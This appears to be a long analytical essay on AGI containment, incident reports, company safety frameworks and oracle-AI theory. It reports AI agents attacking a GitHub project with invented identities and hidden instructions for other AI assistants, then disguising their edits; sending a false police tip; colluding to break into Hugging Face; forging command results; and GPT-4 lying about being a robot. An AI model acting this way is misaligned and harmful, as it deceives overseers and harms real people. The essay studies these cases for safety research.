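AISI placed its agents in a cyber range, a simulated network where they had to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and 43 of those runs used Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

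In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

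The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, although the agent also sent messages and files to other real people to try to get them to run the files.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so no sandbox failed. It had not told them what they must not do there, as the legal news service Out-Law notes, and it had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task appear impossible within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed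 for the intended solution.

AISI is now restricting what agents can reach on the internet, adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

It remains unclear how the agent understood the situation. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it appears to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. This belief is a poor excuse, because correcting it in AISI's later replays did not reduce the attacks. Anthropic's own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

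A list of permitted websites, a tool network administrators have used for decades, would have prevented the attack on the project. Code review, another ordinary practice, stopped the malicious code. AISI warns, however, that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. Ordinary security would probably have been enough if AISI had seen the need for it. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now says evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, which is the starting point of AGI containment.

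### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude was working on evaluations and internal company tasks, and in most cases it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

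The false tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of all these actions as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". There was no barrier between the model's work and the live web. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The form on the police website exists to accept messages from strangers, so better security there would have helped little. The developer has to provide the remedy, which can be as simple as a copy of the website with no connection to the real one. Software testers routinely use such copies. Because the copies make some evaluations less realistic, AISI wants to restrict internet access rather than remove it.

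The case also suggests that rules covering only the most capable models may fail to prevent incidents that depend more on a model's permissions than on its abilities. Sending a false tip takes no hacking skill, and a test for dangerous abilities would have given no reason to keep Haiku 4.5 away from the form.

### Assigned goals and unexpected means

One reading of these incidents is that the systems pursued the goals people gave them, without any will of their own. AISI says its agent acted as it did to solve the cyber range. OpenAI describes its agents as reward hacking, or finding an unintended way to score well. Developers had trained the agents to persist, and some tasks had no legitimate solution, so the agents kept searching until they found something else to try. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*,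 considers ExploitGym a significant cause and would retire it immediately.

Some of the agents' behaviour fits this account less well. OpenAI found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering credentials and access for the group. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", an instruction nobody at OpenAI had given. This is still weak evidence of an independent will. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents when it gives them a tool for it, and believes the unauthorised cooperation came from that training.

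The usual reply is that containment was designed for this situation. A moderator in the LessWrong discussion points out that people had long predicted capable agents would start from an uninteresting goal, such as passing a test, and work backwards to deception and break-ins. The argument for containment requires only a goal, an obstacle and enough ability to get around it.

The reply is persuasive for containment, but the incidents lend less support to every other AGI measure. Researchers proposed reliable shutdown partly because a system might resist being switched off. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited. A system determined to survive would probably behave differently, though this is only slight evidence about what more capable agents might do.

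Stopping the agents did not remove everything they had made. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Similarly, in AISI's exercise, one agent left account details and instructions in public, which later agents found and used. The agents had in effect built a shared memory that no developer had given them. An off switch therefore has to be accompanied by a search for whatever the agents left behind.

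### How often it happens, and what nobody finds

Case reports show that something can happen but are a poor guide to how often it does. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most 3.5% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but about 58% of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Because the agents influenced one another, none of these percentages is the chance that an agent working alone would do the same.

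In AISI's exercise, agents acted against real targets in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Even if those 44 runs were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents if the true rate were as high as 6.6%. The results are also weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

After four incidents in which a misconfigured test connected Claude to real systems, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This suggests that severe cases were rare in those records, assuming Claude can reliably recognise its own misconduct.

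Wijk and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it, although the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained command results that agents had forged. The forgeries they found were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to find.

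OpenAI also limited the investigators to seven questions about the period up to 13 July, which excluded the later compromise of its own systems and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It could remove non-public information from the report. One LessWrong commenter argues that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. The investigators took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that in some drafting decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

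In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that it was a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models. Undisclosed incidents are a more serious concern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Until they do, a company that searches its records carefully will tend to look more dangerous than one that does not.

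One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. If agents become better at forging their records, the number of known incidents could fall while the true number rises.

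## Which measures developers and governments have applied, and what reviewers found

Developers began applying AGI-style precautions to language models long before the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and had outsiders test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in 2023. The leading companies have since written rules specifying which abilities require stronger safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a model from the public. Outsiders have difficulty judging how well these precautions worked because the companies hold most of the evidence.

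### GPT-2 and GPT-4

GPT-2 could continue a passage in fluent English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. In February 2019 the company published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI looked for misuse between stages and reported no strong evidence of any. The delay may have given others time to prepare, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need a delay. The staged release imposed little burden, but it kept a model of that size from the public for only six of the nine months OpenAI waited, because two graduate students published their own replication in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

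Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and avoid shutdown. A system would need these abilities to escape containment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model was ineffective at them. In one exercise, a freelance worker asked the model whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a visual impairment. The test was weak evidence about the released model because the testers could not retrain the model and never had the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways that mattered for some of these tasks.

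One early critic thought GPT-4 should probably not have passed. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website by a member of a European standards group, compares AI with car engineering and virology. Car engineers rate each component by how bad a failure would be, how likely it is to cause an accident and how easily the driver could recover. The author argues that nobody could do this for a language model, because nobody knows everything it can do and it has few separable parts. Virologists handle a virus of unknown lethality in the most secure type of laboratory, and the author wanted AI to be treated with the same caution by default.

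That default would have withheld a model that millions of people used without any catastrophe of the kind the author feared. The good outcome does not prove that the risk was acceptable beforehand, but the benefits lost would have been large. Anthropic nevertheless used the comparison with laboratories later in 2023, when it modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on laboratory biosafety levels.

### What experts recommended

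In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. By AGI labs they meant companies trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and others doing similar research. The experts rated 50 proposed practices. On average 85.2% agreed with a practice, and 98% agreed with each of these seven:

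- assessing risks before deployment
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- having outsiders audit models
- red teaming
- restricting how people may use a model
- monitoring systems and their uses
- reviewing research internally before publishing it

Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, about 54% of those invited would still have supported each of the seven. The choice of whom to invite matters more. Schuett and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, picked the 92 for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, which will tend to leave out experts who think AGI is a distraction. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from the labs agreed more strongly on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16), so the labs' own experts were not resisting outside demands.

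Support was weaker for practices that would slow a company down or expose it to rivals. About 16% of the experts disagreed that labs should avoid sudden jumps in capability, and nearly 14% disagreed that labs should treat an update like a new model. The argument from learning most directly supports the second of these precautions. The survey covered what labs should do in general, not what GPT-4 needed, and the experts did not have to weigh any practice against its drawbacks.

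*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts more directly about the effectiveness of 27 measures. The experts included specialists in critical infrastructure, weapons and discrimination as well as AI safety. The three highest-rated measures were sharing incident reports and security information, outside audits before deployment, and risk assessment before deployment. Two of these were also among the seven in the 2023 survey, so the earlier result does not depend entirely on asking AGI specialists.

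More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. DW11 (2026) notes in *DW11's Shortform* that the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer but no chief executives. The letter lists only people who agree with it, so it doesn't show what share of employees hold this view.

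### From a test result to a safeguard

The leading developers now tie safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability defined in advance, regardless of whether a model is AGI. When tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the company is supposed to have certain protections in place before it goes further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, separates "high" abilities, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from "critical" ones, which could open new routes. A model with a high ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a critical ability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, sets "critical capability levels", and the company runs early-warning tests so that it can plan security and release conditions before a model reaches one.

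The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set thresholds for models' abilities, including one for biological weapons. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below every threshold. It could also deploy a model that had passed one if it had put the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need anything stronger.

In May 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by asking people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to its system card, those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with them as a precaution.

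Anthropic published its plan for those safeguards in October 2024 and has kept it online (Anthropic, 2026). Automatic classifiers check requests and replies in real time, and slower monitoring looks for patterns of misuse. Staff respond to newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of getting round the restrictions). Anthropic can adjust some restrictions for vetted users. To protect the model weights, the plan called for several people to authorise access and for decoy copies that would reveal an intruder.

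Anthropic built biological safeguards because its models passed a threshold that required them. In an account reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei says the company has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and he counts the safeguards among its commercially costly decisions. But the requirement did not ensure that the safeguards kept working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The discovery led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

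The scheme also depends on tests that bring out a model's full ability. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk low. But a test that underestimates a model can make it appear to be below a threshold it has already passed, and Astra's scores under two harnesses show how large this error can be.

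### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

In biology, evaluators can at least compare people with and without the model. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research, which matters because models that speed up their own development could advance faster than people can check them. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed this threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

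A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it if its rate of progress doubles and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, under the policy's definition, the rate has doubled when one year brings the progress that would take two at the baseline rate. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily be enough, since progress also depends on other factors, such as computing power.

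In August 2026 Anthropic put the ratio below 2. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's unredacted report. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

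On 10 November Anthropic told the US financial regulator, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than observations of current ones. A day earlier it had published a system card in which it judged, with uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's direction. Acting on a forecast makes sense for this danger, since benchmarks can show that research has sped up only after it has happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not disclosed which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

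In response, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic alignment assessments. These are AGI safety measures in the original sense, because they treat the company's own AI systems as possible adversaries.

Anthropic's current policy does not include an automatic stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular risk reports. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.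 In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin charges that the rewrite abandoned the unilateral commitment to slow or stop. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, and Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, though, and the earlier commitment was valuable because it applied even when stopping would be inconvenient.

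### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), concluded that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real, about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

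The head start helped only to the extent that people could use it to fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. By November, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% had therefore been fixed, although the ledger may be missing some repairs. Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore gave defenders about two months, and most of the known flaws were still unfixed when it ended.

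Amodei includes the delay to Mythos in his list of costly decisions. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. Anthropic's motive has little bearing on whether the precaution worked, but it does affect how likely the company is to repeat it.

In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct more than its ability (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for a new model. Nobody can know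 what GPT-6.1 would have done in public, but a month is a short delay for keeping back an agent with a known tendency to exceed its authority.

OpenAI has also paused training twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and the second came in September, when the company disclosed another escape from a sandbox, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Between the two pauses, Pachocki warned that no lab was ready to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His warning was about future training and left room to carry on for a while, but it is still a striking admission from the chief scientist of a company that had released its most capable public model three days before. Curi and colleagues quote a reply from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who noted that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do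 the opposite. The two pauses and the shelved model are better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than Pachocki's essay.

### METR's review of the low-risk claim

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that catastrophe from its models is unlikely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low". To support the later rating, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good enough at acting covertly to do much harm in secret, and that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

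METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers concluded that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

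The reason for a low rating determines how long it lasts. Let *c* be the chance that a model has the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe, *m* the chance that it would try if it had them, and *f* the chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is

*c* × *m* × *f*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 1%, *m* is 10% and *f* is 50%. The risk is then 0.05%. If the next model raises *c* to 50% while its alignment and the safeguards stay the same, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%. METR's agreement doesn't prove that the safeguards suffice, because it rests on a small *c* rather than a small *f*. The agreement applies to models up to July, and developers are working to increase *c*.

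Outsiders also find it increasingly hard to measure the models' limits. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its capabilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this conclusion partly on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and based its assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

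The reviewers' independence has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions at its request. METR had much deeper access for its November study of automated research. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR about much of the evidence for its conclusion.

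METR has been willing to disagree with the company, which makes that trust more reasonable. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### Products with safeguards and internal models without them

Withholding a model from the public does not reduce the risk inside the company, where staff and agents may still use it, sometimes with fewer protections than customers get. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the labs have often had little safety testing, and Gioino quotes him as saying that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models without product safeguards in the evaluations that led to break-ins.

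To measure a model's full ability, other evaluators, like AISI, switch off the filters that block hacking requests. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity tests. Protection then depends on the sandbox, but the evaluators did not make sure that it was secure.

The practice also makes published safety results less informative. Chan suggested that the evaluations companies release may not represent the conditions in which they use their models. A customer can reasonably rely on a test of the finished product with its filters on, but that test is much weaker evidence about an agent that works with fewer filters inside the developer's network, where it may be close to the weights and training code.

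Companies have begun to assess this risk separately. Anthropic's August report covers unreleased models and describes the monitoring, sandboxes and automatic blocks the company applies to internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Calvin alleges that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, outsiders have little legal power over internal deployment, where the most serious known incidents began.

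### The EU's threshold and the US accord

GovAI says company frameworks like Anthropic's provided a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need

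6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line. Its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the presumption is wrong in its case, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line.

Before training finishes, a company can calculate whether a model will cross a compute threshold, without having to define AGI. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because the number of training operations does not change when a customer gives an agent access to a bank account, or when a better harness raises its score from 38.6% to 98.4%. Developers and governments can best use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then base safety measures on the results.

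The US has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, so the title is not a claim about the models' capabilities. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. How much the audits reveal will depend on those standards and on what the companies let the auditors see and publish.

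### The case against restraint

The harms of restraint are easy to overlook because the people affected often don't know it, such as patients who miss out on a treatment that a delayed model would have helped to find. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he moved from biology to AI because he thought it was the most effective way to speed up medical research. He considers a halt to AI development undesirable partly for this reason. He also thinks it infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the last point more bluntly to Breitbart in September, saying that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Curi et al.).

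These arguments are strongest against a long halt by one company or country. If a rival is six months behind, a developer that stops for a year gives up its lead, and the world gets a similar model anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Withholding a model can also concentrate power among those who keep access to it, as Howard warned. Amodei runs an AI company and Bessent serves a government that wants to win the race, so both have an interest in the conclusion, but the strategic problem is still real.

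Competition can also be a reason for common rules. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes all the leading companies to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. If so, each company might accept a precaution it would not take alone, as long as its rivals had to take it too. Amodei takes a similar position. He rejects a pause but wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators with employee-like access, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

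The objection from China is much weaker against the measures that failed in July. A company can isolate its test network, monitor its internal agents and keep its classifiers working without giving up a model or waiting for a treaty. These precautions take money and staff time, and they may slow some experiments. But OpenAI paused training twice, both times after escapes, which suggests that going without the precautions can also cause delays.

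## The theory of how advice shifts decision power

Sandboxes and permissions limit what an AI system can do with tools, but many people use a language model that has none. Over months of use, they may gradually stop checking what they read. This weakens the argument that such a model is already safe because it only produces text and anyone can ignore an answer they dislike. The argument is more convincing for a single answer. It also underlies one of the older AGI safety measures, restricting a system to answering questions.

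### Oracle AI and its readers

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed "oracle AI", which is restricted to answering questions, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They assumed that the oracle would be at least as intelligent as a person and run on a single machine, and that its operators could reset it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, because people act on its answers.

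In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would be safe even in a very pessimistic case. They assumed that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the system, and that release would earn the system the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle that maximised its reward would choose such an answer.

Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally an automatic process hides the answer, waits to see what happens and rewards the system for accuracy. The rest of the time, the operators switch the system off with no reward and only then read what it wrote. The system therefore can't increase its reward by manipulating readers, only by being accurate.

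The drawback is that such an oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the oracle publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Rewarding accuracy on published forecasts would create a different problem, because the oracle could forecast 10.5 for the same company and the forecast would make itself come true. The oracle would then be determining the profit as much as predicting it.

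The "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no. Its reward has to depend on one answer at a time. If the reward covered a whole series, the oracle could gain by giving answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, the designers might trust all 32 possible five-bit messages, but two such messages allow 1,024 combinations, and the designers have not established that all of them are safe.

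Today's chatbots have neither protection. They write at length, people read the replies immediately, and the conversation continues. Adding the protections would make chatbots much less useful, because an automatic process can check a forecast of a share price but not advice about whether to leave a job.

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) extended these concerns to systems well below human level and disputed the view that a system producing only text could do little serious harm. By their definition, a system manipulates someone when its text bypasses the person's reasoning, creates a faulty belief or emotion, or puts the person under pressure, and the person therefore responds in a way that benefits the system, for example by raising its reward. The system does not need to intend this. If developers reward high ratings, training can favour text that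 influences the person giving the rating, which Kenton and colleagues call feedback tampering. One remedy they suggest is to have someone other than the user rate the conversation.

Kenton and colleagues argued from definitions and possible cases, so their paper does not establish how often manipulation happens. It does show that the worry about oracles does not depend on superintelligence, because an oracle has an incentive to manipulate its readers whenever they can be influenced and can affect its reward.

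### The right to decide and control over the decision

A person who ignores advice can lose out when the adviser knows more than they do. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this with chess programs, some trained to help a player win and others to make the player lose, without telling the player which kind is giving the advice. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a simpler game, in which a prize is behind one of several doors and only the adviser knows which. With ten doors, a player who guesses has a 10% chance of winning. If there is a 20% chance that the adviser is friendly, following the advice doubles the player's chance to 20%, even though the adviser is probably hostile. The player therefore has a good reason to follow the advice, despite being free to ignore it.

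Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows much less about the options and their aims are similar enough, she does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the manager keeps the right to decide.

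In their model, the manager learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the adviser learns enough to recommend a project with probability *e*. The best project is worth *B* to the manager. The adviser's favourite is worth a fraction *a* of that to her on average. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*.

Suppose *E* is 20%, *e* is 90% and *a* is 70%. The adviser's choice then prevails in 72% of decisions, because the manager is uninformed 80% of the time and the adviser has a recommendation in 90% of those cases. The manager still benefits, because she can expect about 0.70*B*, compared with 0.20*B* if she had no adviser and worked no harder.

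The formula also shows why a better adviser can lead to less checking. Each unit increase in *E* adds (1 − *ea*)*B*, or 0.37*B* with these figures. If the adviser improves until *e* is 99% and *a* is 95%, the benefit falls to about 0.06*B*. A sensible manager would then spend less time forming her own view, and the adviser would gain more real authority. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency have the same effect, since both leave less time to investigate. Many people turn to a chatbot because they are overloaded or in a hurry.

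In Aghion and Tirole's theory, one benefit of giving up control is that subordinates work harder on proposals when their superiors seldom overrule them. A language model presumably does not need this encouragement, so this reason for leaving employees alone does not apply to it.

An adviser can also gain real authority by choosing which options a person sees. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes this point about research, where a system that selects the hypotheses can shape a study without any right to approve it. The paper argues that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies similar reasoning to the off switch. Someone who holds the switch but lacks the information to judge when to use it has formal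 but little real authority over the system.

The company that trained a model may hold some of the real authority over decisions made with its advice. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested whether models would reverse a recommendation in 20 decision scenarios when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. A version of Meta's Llama with alignment training was substantially less able to reverse its recommendations than the version without it, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. A manager can rewrite the prompt but cannot change that training. Some of the rigidity is desirable because it keeps a model from recommending something dangerous, but the same training also narrows the model's legitimate recommendations. Either way, the manager may mistake a limit set by the vendor for an independent judgement about the case.

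### How reliance changes in Oberman's model

Aghion and Tirole explain why someone might defer to an adviser on one decision. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what happens when deference grows through repeated use. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver has the same goals but follows every turn, has lost the habit of overruling the assistant, and could not work out the route alone.

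In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Reliance, written ε, is the share of behaviour that follows advice. It changes according to

ε(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)ε(*t*) + η(1 − ε(*t*)),

where:

- *t* is the number of the round, so ε(*t*) is reliance now and ε(*t*+1) is reliance in the next round.
- δ (delta) is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round.
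- η (eta) is how strongly the current message builds reliance. It is zero for a plain answer and positive for a flattering message or one that encourages dependence.
- 1 − ε(*t*) is the share of behaviour that does not yet follow advice, and so the room left for reliance to grow.

If η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, one such message raises it from zero to 1%, and a second raises it to 1.99%. Each message adds slightly less than the last because less independent behaviour remains. If reliance does fade, constant encouragement brings it towards η/(η + δ), which is 50% when both are 0.01.

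Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. In his simplest example, the person repeatedly chooses between a hard task they value and an easy one they do not. Without advice, they would always choose the valued task. If the adviser always recommends the easy task, a person with reliance ε can guarantee only a share 1 − ε of the value they would get without advice.

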